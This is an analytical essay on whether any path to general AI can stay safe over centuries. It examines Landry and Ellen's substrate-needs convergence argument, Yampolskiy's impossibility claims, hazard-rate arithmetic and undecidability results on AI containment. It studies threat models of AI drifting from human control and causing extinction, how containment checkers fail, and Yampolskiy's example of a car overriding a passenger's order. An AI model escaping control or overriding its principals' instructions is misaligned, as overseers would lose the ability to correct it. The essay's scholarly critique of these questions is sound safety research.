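# Whether any path to general AI can remain safe over long time horizons

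## What is claimed, and what would prove it

General AI (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Most research on making such a system safe assumes that this is possible, even if it is hard. A small group of writers thinks it is impossible. In its strongest form, their claim is that no design, owner or policy can keep general AI from causing human extinction over centuries. On this view, a well-built system in careful hands might behave well for decades, but it would eventually cause extinction just as a badly built one would. The introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of essays on the theory at the centre of the debate, concludes that the only way to be safe from general AI is not to build it.

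The strongest version of the claim comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher who works outside the AI safety field. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at the programme AI Safety Camp, regards Landry as a mentor and has done much of the restating of his argument for AI researchers. Will Petillo has written a short, orderly summary of it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reaches a similar conclusion differently. He collects impossibility results from many fields and argues that they limit anyone's ability to control an advanced AI.

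These writers add a concern about duration to older worries about AI. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, lists four requirements for safe AI on the usual account. Developers need a reliable way to give an AI goals and a way to pick goals they can accept. They must choose goals that suit humanity as a whole and not only themselves, and safe systems must outcompete unsafe ones. Petillo adds a fifth requirement, that a system which starts out safe must stay safe at scale and over the long term. Landry and Ellen hold that the fifth is impossible to meet, even if the first four are met.

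### The terms

"Safe" has a minimal meaning in this debate. In *Limits to Control*, Ellen (2025) counts an AI as safe if the conditions its operations create stay within the range people need to survive, whether or not people are free or prosperous. This low standard makes the impossibility claim bolder, since the claim is that general AI will fail to meet even that. The definition also covers accidents, so an AI that poisons the air as a by-product is unsafe even if it never intends harm.

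The meaning of "long term" is less settled. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines it as forever in theory and over a thousand years in practice, but elsewhere Ellen writes of "decades to centuries" or of hundreds of years. Landry estimates that the process he describes would wipe out the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen reports this estimate and supports it by arguing that machines might change faster than living things did, since they can copy code almost instantly and replace parts in days or months, but gives no calculation. Five hundred years is still a fair working figure, because Landry, the boldest of these writers, expects his prediction to come true within that time.

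Controlling a system means influencing it so that it stays within a chosen set of states. Alignment means that an AI has goals people would endorse, so that it acts well without anyone forcing it to. Many alignment researchers concede that people could not control a far more intelligent AI by force, and hope to align it instead. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, argues that any general limit on control would also limit alignment, because an AI with good goals still has to keep detecting and correcting effects on the world that depart from those goals, in a repeating loop of sensing and acting. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that an aligned AI wants good outcomes from the start, and that one intelligent enough to foresee the danger Ellen describes would choose some other course.

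The most important definition is of self-sufficient AI, which Ellen now calls "fully autonomous AI". It means an AI that, together with its factories, power and supply chains, can maintain and replace its own parts without people. The strongest argument applies only to such systems, and Ellen has explained why using the example of a semiconductor factory. If leaking chemicals kill too many workers, the others leave and production stops. The factory also depends on miners, builders, power engineers and much of the wider economy, so people's need to stay alive limits what the factory can become, whether or not its managers care. Once machines do all those jobs, that limit disappears and only deliberate control can keep the system safe.

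In the 2023 post, Ellen combined the two ideas by defining general AI as learning machinery that needs no people to run or maintain it. By that definition, a fully automated economy would count as general AI even with no single mind in charge, but a brilliant system that human engineers maintain in a data centre would not. It is better to keep the terms separate, because a reader could accept Landry's whole argument and still favour building general AI, provided that people kept running the chip plants and power stations. Ruling out that option requires a further argument that general AI would not stay dependent on people.

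### Four strengths of claim

Someone who says that general AI cannot be made safe may mean any of these:

- No certainty: nobody can guarantee beyond all doubt that the AI will never cause extinction.
- No ceiling: nobody can keep the risk below an acceptable level over the long term.
- Practically unavoidable: extinction will almost surely follow within a few centuries.
- Necessary: extinction follows from the nature of such systems, and no version of them could avoid it.

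Almost everyone would accept the "no certainty" claim, which is equally true of bridges and vaccines. Yampolskiy's best-known comparison, which Ellen (2025) quotes in *Designing for perpetual control*, appears to be a claim of this kind. Yampolskiy said in 2024 that AI developers are promising a "perpetual safety device" that will always guarantee that each new version of a self-rewriting system is as safe as the last. Denying this guarantee doesn't imply that anything will go wrong. For that, Yampolskiy needs the additional premise that small risks add up over an endless run of versions.

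Ellen makes the "no ceiling" claim under the name "uncontainability". In *The Control Problem*, Ellen denies that anyone can establish a valid statistical guarantee that the chance of extinction stays below some reasonable percentage X. Ellen leaves X open, so the demand is for an acceptably low risk over centuries, not zero risk. Critics who answer that nothing in life is certain have missed this. If X were 1% over 500 years, the AI would need a hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet) of about one in 50,000. That is demanding, but engineers know how to discuss standards of this kind.

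A risk may be low even if nobody can show that it is, as with a sound aircraft that has never been inspected. Ellen's definition requires showing that the risk is low, so an AI could fail Ellen's test and then do no harm for ten thousand years. Ellen addresses this gap with the precautionary principle, holding that uncontainability alone is reason enough never to come near building general AI.

Landry goes further. On the estimate of less than 500 years, extinction is practically unavoidable on a timescale that matters to human plans. Landry has also written that one can know today, with complete certainty, that no present or future technology could align general AI. Ellen claims necessity in milder words, saying that the chance of extinction approaches certainty given enough time and that the trend could not be otherwise. Petillo tries to show only that the theory is plausible. He declines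 to say whether he believes it, though he reports that he has become less sceptical.

The claim of necessity does not include the practical one. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction were one in a million and never changed. Extinction would be certain over infinite time, but its probability over 500 years would be about 0.05%. A commenter on Petillo's essay made much the same complaint, that everything possible happens in infinite time. Petillo answered that the arguments he was summarising do not rely on infinite time. In that case, they need to establish a rate as well as a direction, and a rate is harder to derive from general principles.

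Pessimists about AI need not accept these stronger claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research and one of its most pessimistic figures, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity is on course to fail to secure even a significant chance of there being any survivors. Yet he adds, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle."

### What a proof would look like

Landry and Ellen hope for a proof by contradiction, in which one assumes that a thing exists and derives something false. The standard example from physics, and the one that Yampolskiy and Ellen both invoke, is the perpetual motion machine. Suppose that a machine runs in a repeating cycle, takes in no energy, and does a positive amount of work W in each cycle. At the end of a cycle the machine is back in its starting state, so its stored energy has not changed. Conservation of energy requires that

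energy taken in = work done + change in stored energy

which here becomes 0 = W + 0. So W is zero, contrary to the assumption. The argument covers every machine of this type, including designs nobody has thought of yet, and it requires no prototypes. One can see the appeal when the experiment in question might kill everyone.

Ellen proposes the same procedure for AI, which is to define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe", state the physical and logical rules that any such system must obey, and reason from these to whether controlling the system is compatible with its staying safe. Ellen allows that the two could prove compatible, since flying machines also once seemed impossible. Ellen considers it a nitpick to object that nobody can be wholly certain even of the laws of physics. If a derivation rests on premises that science has never falsified, and other researchers verify it, Ellen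 argues that this should be enough to move resources from controlling general AI to stopping it.

The argument needs an equivalent of the conservation law, which is hard to find. Ellen proposes an inequality, that the control needed to keep the AI safe exceeds the control that any system can have. But energy is measured in joules, and nobody in this debate has yet put "control needed" and "control available" on a common scale. The conservation law also forbids endless work only from a machine with no outside energy, whereas a self-sufficient AI could draw on sunlight or fuel and use some of it to repair itself, as animals and plants do. Ellen partly accepts this, saying that the learning machine in the comparison would keep running but drift away from what its builders intended. That may be true, but it does not follow from conservation of energy.

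Yudkowsky set out a more exact target in 2006, in a passage that Ellen quotes. An impossibility proof, he wrote, would have to establish one of two things:

1. An AI cannot copy itself to new hardware, or modify itself, in such a way that its decision-making stays knowably stable and the total chance of failure over many rounds of modification stays low.
2. Nobody can tie the AI's decision-making, knowably and with a low total chance of failure, to the results its programmers aimed at, as the AI's own changing model of the world represents those results.

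In January 2005, Yudkowsky's *Technical definitions of FAI* divided the problem of building a friendly AI into four tasks: describe a class of properties ("invariants") that a self-improving system could provably keep, design a system that can prove that it will keep such a property, translate a human intention into such a property, and "intend something good". A proof of either statement in the 2006 passage would show that this plan cannot work.

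Both statements concern a low chance of failure that people can know to be low, so they belong with the "no ceiling" claim. Neither would show that extinction must follow. The second covers only results as the AI represents them, so it leaves out the side effects that the AI does not represent, which Landry and Ellen fear most. An AI might keep its goals perfectly, pursue them faithfully in its own picture of the world, and still let its factories poison the ground. To meet Yudkowsky's standard, Landry would have to show that unforeseen effects also change how the AI makes decisions.

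### The argument in outline

Without its notation, Landry's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Limits to control. No system can sense, model and correct all the effects of its own parts, so machinery that modifies itself will always have some effects that it did not foresee.
2. Selection for self-maintenance. Some of those effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or to get copied. Such parts become more common, and the AI does not have enough control to stop this.
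3. Conflicting physical needs. The conditions that suit hardware and its manufacture differ from the conditions people need to survive.
4. Therefore a self-sufficient AI will, over time, remake its surroundings to suit its hardware, and people will die out.

Ellen and Petillo call this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of and runs on. Their theory doesn't require any part of the machinery to have goals, unlike the more familiar worry that an AI will seize resources because they are useful for almost any plan.

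Petillo divides the argument into nine steps, and it depends most on the fifth. This step is the claim that an AI would need more control to preserve its original goals against selection than any type of system can have. The first premise above supports only the weaker claim that control is incomplete. Incomplete control can still be enough for some purposes, as when a thermostat holds a room's temperature steady with almost no information about the air. Petillo says that proving the fifth step is outside the scope of his essay. Commenters identified that step as the crux, and Ellen agreed.

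Incomplete control is not enough to make the argument either, because people live with it too. One reader of *Designing for perpetual control* pointed out that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic applies to it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, observed that the long-term results of having a child are hard to analyse too, and that people have children without anyone calling it reckless. Ellen replied to Christiano that a child has the same organic make-up as its parents and needs the same air, water and temperatures, while an AI does not. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, because if hardware and people could share a planet, unforeseen effects and selection would make the future strange but not lethal.

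Two other arguments often appear alongside this one and should be judged separately. The argument from undecidability uses results such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. Roman Yen, in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, uses the theorem to argue that no error-correcting system could recognise all the unsafe code an AI might write. This argument needs no premise about factories or selection and would apply even to a single computer. By itself, it gives no reason to expect a disaster.

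According to the argument from competition, firms and states that hand more work to machines outdo those that hold back, until people no longer have the means to intervene. The argument requires no hidden process among machine parts, and it offers a reason why an AI that depends on people might become self-sufficient. But it depends on rivalry, so an effective treaty or a single dominant AI could defeat it. Petillo and Yen maintain that substrate-needs convergence would proceed even inside such an AI.

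### How researchers received it

Ellen recalls first reading a draft of Landry's with some aversion to its ambiguous prose and to Landry's confidence. Some of the points stayed with Ellen, who began writing summaries for LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, after a mutual contact pressed the matter.

Yen's essay summarizes Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* for lay readers. The dialogue argues that people and machines need separate environments and that only the machines can maintain the barrier between them. Because people have nothing to offer in exchange, the machines have no reason to maintain it. A reader named Linda objected that this restates the ordinary alignment problem, in which an AI will not care about people unless someone builds it to. The essay does not address whether anyone can build such an AI. I think substrate-needs convergence is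 the better reply to Linda, since its defenders apply it even to an AI that starts out caring about people.

Christiano's criticism was harsher. He lightly read an essay in which Landry likens his method to Galois theory (the branch of algebra that shows why some equations have no general solution by formula), and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". The essay referred to "our proof" but contained none. He wrote that its mentions of famous theorems were at best an allegory with no mathematics behind them, and that the next step was a clearer explanation. He also said he did not intend to engage in depth.

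Ellen answered that Christiano had judged years of work by one overview, and that an outline of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems would have failed the same test. Ellen also complained of a double standard, because Christiano had written that it "feels" as though avoiding the worst misalignment should be possible, and nobody had demanded a proof of that. This complaint has some merit, since Yampolskiy noted in 2021 that nobody had published a rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable, either. The comparison with Gödel is weaker, because Christiano had asked for a link to a full derivation, and Gödel published his in 1931, where specialists could check it line by line.

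Ellen later replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning", explaining that Landry works in his own analytical notation, not in mathematics. Readers kept asking for the derivation. A commenter on *The Control Problem* (June 2023) asked where the promised logical necessity was, since machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the commenter was thinking of what machines plan, while the theory concerns effects that no machine plans or tracks. When a reader of Petillo's essay requested a link to the proof of the fifth step, Ellen asked whether readers would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar language, and appealed for patience. Ellen then listed what one would have to examine, chiefly how far selection reaches among an AI's parts and how far control reaches. This is a sensible research programme, but the fifth step remains unproved.

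The most promising attempt to make the argument checkable is a mathematical model that Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for work on existential risk, began working on with Landry. In June 2025 both were among the researchers announced for a three-day workshop on limits to control at the University of Louisville, along with Yampolskiy. According to Ellen, the model addresses how closely an AI's workings resemble a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes unpredictably with any change to its input, and how narrow the range of conditions safe for people is. The model is meant to show uncontainability, so success would support the "no ceiling" claim but leave the question of necessity open. One sceptical reader of the research proposal expected the resulting theorem to be only slightly relevant to real AI because its premises would be too strong.

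## How small risks add up over centuries

The simplest argument against lasting safety, which requires no theory about factories or selection, is that a system that keeps changing will eventually reach a fatal state. In *Designing for perpetual control* (October 2025), Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine" that runs without people and keeps modifying itself in response to the world. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the sequences of changes that would keep it running are safe for people. Ellen asks whether the machine would therefore eventually end up in one of the unsafe ones. No real machine would run for ever, so Ellen offers this one as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine of physics, and argues that the longer people want a real AI to stay safe, the more their task resembles the impossible one of keeping the perpetual machine safe.

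In June 2024, Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy on his podcast how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilisation within a hundred years (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Yampolskiy again compared the problem to perpetual motion, this time speaking of "a perpetual safety machine". He said developers might do well with the next few models, but the models would keep improving, begin to modify themselves and encounter hostile people. Humanity could not recover from extinction the way a hacking victim can by getting a new password, so he argued that developers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. He granted that defenders could keep up for a while, but said "you cannot do it indefinitely".

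Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from this podcast into premises. They add one that Yampolskiy left unstated, that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. This is true, but humanity's survival doesn't require bug-free software, because most bugs are harmless. If an AI developed 1,000 faults a year and one fault in 50 million was fatal to humanity, the chance of extinction would be 0.002% a year. Yampolskiy would answer that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail. That is a good reason to expect a larger share of faults to be fatal, but it doesn't establish how large. Koçak and colleagues compare his premises with those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects gradual development and a steady supply of countermeasures. They trace the disagreement largely to different views on how fast capability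 will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

### The survival formula

Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, and divide the future into short intervals of length Δt. Someone alive at the start of an interval survives it with probability 1 − h(t)Δt. The chance of surviving them all is the product of these terms. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the logarithm of 1 − x is close to −x when x is small. As the intervals shrink, the chance of surviving to time T therefore becomes

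S(T) = e^(−H(T)), where H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

H is the cumulative hazard, the total hazard up to time T. If the hazard rate is constant, H is the rate multiplied by T. At 1% a year for 500 years, H is 5 and the chance of survival is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. At 0.1% a year, H is 0.5 and the chance is 61%. For 99% survival over 500 years, H must be about 0.01, which gives a rate of 0.002% a year, the one in 50,000 mentioned earlier.

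People planning for the next few years can easily accept a rate of risk that would be ruinous if it lasted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1% a month. A single company that stayed at that limit would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe within thirty months, and about a 0.25% chance of avoiding one for fifty years.

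The formula also gives the average annual hazard that the boldest predictions require. For extinction to be 99% likely within 500 years, the hazard must average about 0.9% a year. Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the probability of extinction from AGI above 99.99%. Reaching that probability within a century would require an average hazard of about 9% a year.

### Why a risk above zero is not enough

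Now let the hazard start at 0.1% a year and halve every 50 years. The cumulative hazard over all future time is

H(∞) = 0.001 × 50 / ln 2 ≈ 0.072

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−0.072), or about 93%. In this example, the system never stops changing and no year is free of risk, yet extinction probably never happens. Something that could happen in every year of an endless future need not happen at all.

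| Hazard rate | Survival after 100 years | After 500 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% a year, constant | 90% | 61% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.002% a year, constant | 99.8% | 99% | 82% | 0 |
| 0.1% a year, halving every 50 years | 95% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| The same, but never below 0.01% a year | 95% | 91% | 35% | 0 |

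*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how technological progress affects the chance of catastrophe. In the model, long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over all time, is finite. A falling rate doesn't guarantee this. In one example, technology raises the hazard rate in proportion to time raised to the power k, while safety measures divide it by the square of time. The cumulative hazard is finite if k is below 1. If k is 1.5, the rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain in the end.

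A hazard that declines slowly enough can then doom humanity eventually, even if it falls toward zero, but this may take a very long time. Suppose that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls to half of that after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on. The yearly hazards add up to infinity, yet the chance of surviving a million years is about 61%. For any period that matters to human plans, the argument works only if the hazard stays above some fixed level greater than zero.

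The floor also has to be high to matter much over a few centuries. In the last row of the table, a floor of 0.01% a year makes extinction certain eventually, but it lowers the chance of surviving the first 500 years by only about two percentage points. Natural disasters also set a low floor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from them is below one in 870,000 a year, or less than 0.06% over 500 years.

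Ellen's question about the learning machine includes no such minimum risk. Most of the paths a car could take from a given spot leave the road, but drivers reach their destinations because they steer. Similarly, a large number of unsafe sequences of changes implies a high risk only if the machine changes more or less at random, or if its control over those changes fails at some minimum rate. Ellen comes close to this issue in a note to the post, granting that the code responsible for control might change rarely while other parts change fast, but leaves open whether that stability would be enough to keep the rest of the machine safe.

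### What could hold the hazard up or bring it down

Continual self-modification could supply a floor if every change were a fresh gamble. An AI that changed itself once a day would make about 182,500 changes in 500 years. For 99% survival, the average change could carry no more than about a one in 18 million chance of disaster. If the AI made changes a thousand times as often, each would have to be a thousand times as safe. But the gambles need not be equally dangerous. The AI could test changes before adopting them, undo the bad ones, or stop altering the parts on which safety depends. (Whether safety also survives the handover from one AI to the next is a separate problem.)

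New technology could have the same effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each advance carries some chance of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case where growth without safety measures raises the extinction hazard towards a fixed limit. If society stayed near that limit, the hazard would not fall below a minimum level.

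Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in distinguishing state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from using a technology and builds up for as long as a system of a given power exists, while step hazard comes from developing the technology and arises each time people build a stronger system. Step hazard ends if there are only finitely many dangerous steps to take, but state hazard continues, so a permanent halt to AI progress would leave some risk in place unless the existing systems also became safer.

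A shared cause of failure also limits how far extra safeguards can reduce risk. Suppose that three safeguards each fail in 1% of years, and that disaster requires all three to fail in the same year. If the failures were independent, the risk of disaster would be one in a million a year. But suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all three use, also disables them together once in a thousand years on average. The risk is then at least one in a thousand a year, a thousand times the first figure, and a fourth safeguard running the same software would barely reduce it. Redundant copies of an AI have the same weakness if a single flaw can affect every copy.

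Safety research can reduce the risk that builds up over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, each year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. If a hazard of 1% a year kept falling at that rate, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving for ever. The full model doesn't guarantee this, because hazard in it also rises as AI becomes more capable. The 0.36 is also an assumption. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan's own model concerns an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean extinction.

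Repair can stop the hazard from climbing as parts wear out, but it cannot remove faults that nobody detects. Ending competition might help more, because rivals would no longer have a reason to accept risks for speed, but it would not prevent accidents inside the one system that remained.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot* that technological civilisations may pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to avoid it. Some writers on existential risk think humanity is in such a period now, and that the risk will become low if people survive it. If they are right, the cumulative risk could stay small even though the current rate of risk is high.

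In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the belief that risk will fall greatly needs much better support. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so by their reasoning risk should rise. Anyone who expects a great reduction has to identify what will cause it and show that the cause is strong enough. Thorstad considers a fall from 20% a century to about 0.01%, a factor of 2,000. Work on reducing extinction risk needs that kind of drop to have the astronomical value that some philosophers claim for it. A 99% chance of surviving 500 years would require a smaller fall, to about 0.2% a century, but that is still a factor of 100.

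The usual explanations don't easily account for either figure. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by acting together instead of as rival nations. Thorstad points out that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would give each government at most twenty times as many people to care about. He doubts that this could make reducing the risk more than twenty times as important to them.

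Growing wealth is a stronger reason to think the hazard could fall. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who grow richer gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls, and under some conditions it falls fast enough to make long-run survival possible. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner because it treated consumption, not technology, as the source of risk, and because it assumed that society would spend the best possible amount on safety. The 2024 version lets technology raise the hazard directly, but it still assumes a planner who chooses safety spending well. With self-sufficient AI, people may also no longer be able to refuse a dangerous technology, however much they would pay to avoid it.

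Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger. Partly because of this possibility, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. In a 2022 comment that Pablo quotes in *Duration of the time of perils*, Shulman argued that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. A commenter on Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that humanity may face the danger of superhuman AI only once, since an AI that spared people at the start could stop later ones from harming them.

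This provides the specific cause Thorstad demands, and it is hard to think of another that could reduce so many risks at once. But Shulman's explanation works only if the AI stays aligned for as long as it keeps the peace, and Landry and Ellen deny that it can. Another commenter on the post similarly argued that an AI that did not kill everyone immediately might still fail to hold to human values for several million years. The time of perils hypothesis therefore cannot settle the dispute over long-term safety, because the best argument for it assumes that AI can stay aligned.

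### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The risks in different years can share a cause. For example, whether an AI's design contains a deep flaw does not change from year to year. When they do share a cause, it is a mistake to take a best guess at the yearly risk and multiply the chances of survival as if each year were independent.

Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year, and never changes. Calculating the chance of surviving 500 years in each case and then averaging gives 50%, nearly all of it from the safer case. Compounding the average hazard of about 0.5% a year would wrongly give 8%. Anyone still alive after 500 years should conclude that the hazard was almost certainly the lower one. Their estimate of the yearly risk would have fallen from 0.5% to less than 0.01%, even though nothing about the AI had improved.

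One commenter on Thorstad's post illustrated this with basketball. If forecasters expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the most likely explanation is that the team was better than they thought, not that it was repeatedly lucky. Another comment, which repeats Shulman's list, applies economist Martin Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible rate dominates the average over long periods. To be 99% sure of extinction, one must be at least 99% sure that the hazard will not turn out to be very low or fall quickly. Landry claims this degree of certainty, but compounding cannot justify it.

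The same arithmetic is little reassurance to anyone deciding whether to build such an AI. In the example, the chance of extinction is still 50%, and waiting to find out which case is real could be fatal. This much uncertainty is enough for Ellen's "no ceiling" claim, because people who cannot rule out the dangerous case cannot show that the risk is below 1%.

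## What undecidability proofs say about checking an AI

Several writers argue that it is mathematically impossible to inspect an AI before switching it on and prove that it would never cause a catastrophe. They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that some questions about computer programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer every instance of them correctly in finite time.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

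Some programs halt and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers will halt. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will halt only if such a number exists. Knowing in advance whether it halts would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. Running the program may not help, because after a year without a result it might halt the next day or never.

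The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program halts. Turing proved that there is no such procedure. Suppose that someone had one, called H. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take the text of another as its input. A programmer could then use H to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

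1. It runs H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
2. If H returns "halts", Contrary enters an endless loop.
3. If H returns "runs for ever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary receives its own text as input, it runs for ever if H returns "halts" and halts if H returns "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can do what H was supposed to do.

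Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and a program's behaviour is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. The theorem does not cover how a program is written. A procedure can easily decide, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). Checking how a program is written is useful because it can guarantee something about the program's behaviour. For example, a program that contains no instruction for opening a valve, and no means of acquiring one, will not open the valve.

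### From halting to harm

The best-known application to AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that returns "true" if program R would harm people when it runs on data D, which describes the state of the world. A containment system would call this function first and block any program that failed. Their proof that no such function exists has four steps:

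1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts on I, for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every program. To connect it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program, might receive any input, and has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, went well beyond this conclusion.

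Simulating an arbitrary program is dangerous only if the result can trigger the harmful operation. The proof depends on this, since it treats T as harmless because T runs in isolation. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. They could even let it run them if a reliable check stood between the results and any dangerous equipment.

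Alfonseca and colleagues also infer that any practical checker will have a nonzero error rate, though it may be tiny. However, a checker can err by approving a harmful program or by blocking a harmless one, and only the first error is dangerous. Suppose a checker spends up to an hour searching for a proof that a program is safe, and blocks the program if it finds none. By Rice's theorem, it will block some harmless programs, but it can still avoid approving any harmful ones.

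Linux contains a checker of this kind. Before the core of the operating system runs certain small programs from outside, the checker rejects any that it cannot show will finish and use only permitted memory. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code to get it accepted. Security researchers have also broken in through bugs in the checker, so it has to be correct too.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the impossibility result more directly. Using a formal theory of traits such as being contained or moral, Fox finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general determine whether a checker for a given trait could exist. This weakens one argument for impossibility but does not provide a checker.

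### Proving one program safe

Suppose that an AI's only connection to the world is a valve that would release a lethal gas if opened. Assume for simplicity that its computer has unlimited memory. By the argument above, no procedure can correctly sort all the programs the computer could run into those that open the valve and those that do not. Yet a program that keeps the valve shut and stops is plainly safe, and so are programs that perform calculations of any complexity but have no way to signal the valve.

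CSER gives a similar example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. CSER also compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, though people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It adds that a program can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five internal states. About 40 of the five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming a record holder that runs for 47,176,870 steps. The collaborators solved this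 part of the problem even though the general problem is undecidable. Their proof came 35 years after the record holder was found, which shows how much work it can take to analyse even very small programs.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, is the usual way to prove that a particular program has a given property. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss it for superintelligence because it works only on restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligent AI would take the state of the world as input and would be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. But writing a program in such a language does not make it unverifiable. The program's size and its open-ended environment are more serious obstacles, and neither follows from Turing's proof.

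Yampolskiy (2020) accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that designers could in theory avoid Rice's theorem by building a particular AI with the properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He writes that a leading machine learning conference might have 10,000 attendees, of whom about 100 attend a safety workshop. If safety researchers make up 1% of the field and are ten times as productive as everyone else, he estimates that they have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary" AI.

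This is a forecast about who will build general AI, and Rice's theorem does not make it any more likely. An AI from a careless laboratory would still be one particular program, and someone might be able to prove it safe. But Yampolskiy is right about the practical difficulty. Developers train a large neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they do not usually choose those numbers to make a proof easy.

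### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy also offers his own proof, based on paradox. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and might take the passenger to the gym because it calculates that a workout would do them good.

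To show that explicit control cannot be complete, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order, so no AI can carry out every possible order. But an AI that responded with an error message would fail this test without harming anyone. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, acknowledge that the proof works only under "degenerate conditions" and that it applies equally to people, and even to a person's control over themselves.

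For the other kinds of control, Yampolskiy argues less formally that people must trade control against safety. An AI with better judgement than theirs might protect them, but they would no longer be in charge. This may be a good reason not to build such an AI, but it is not an argument that people would die out. Yampolskiy writes that "Loss of control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk".

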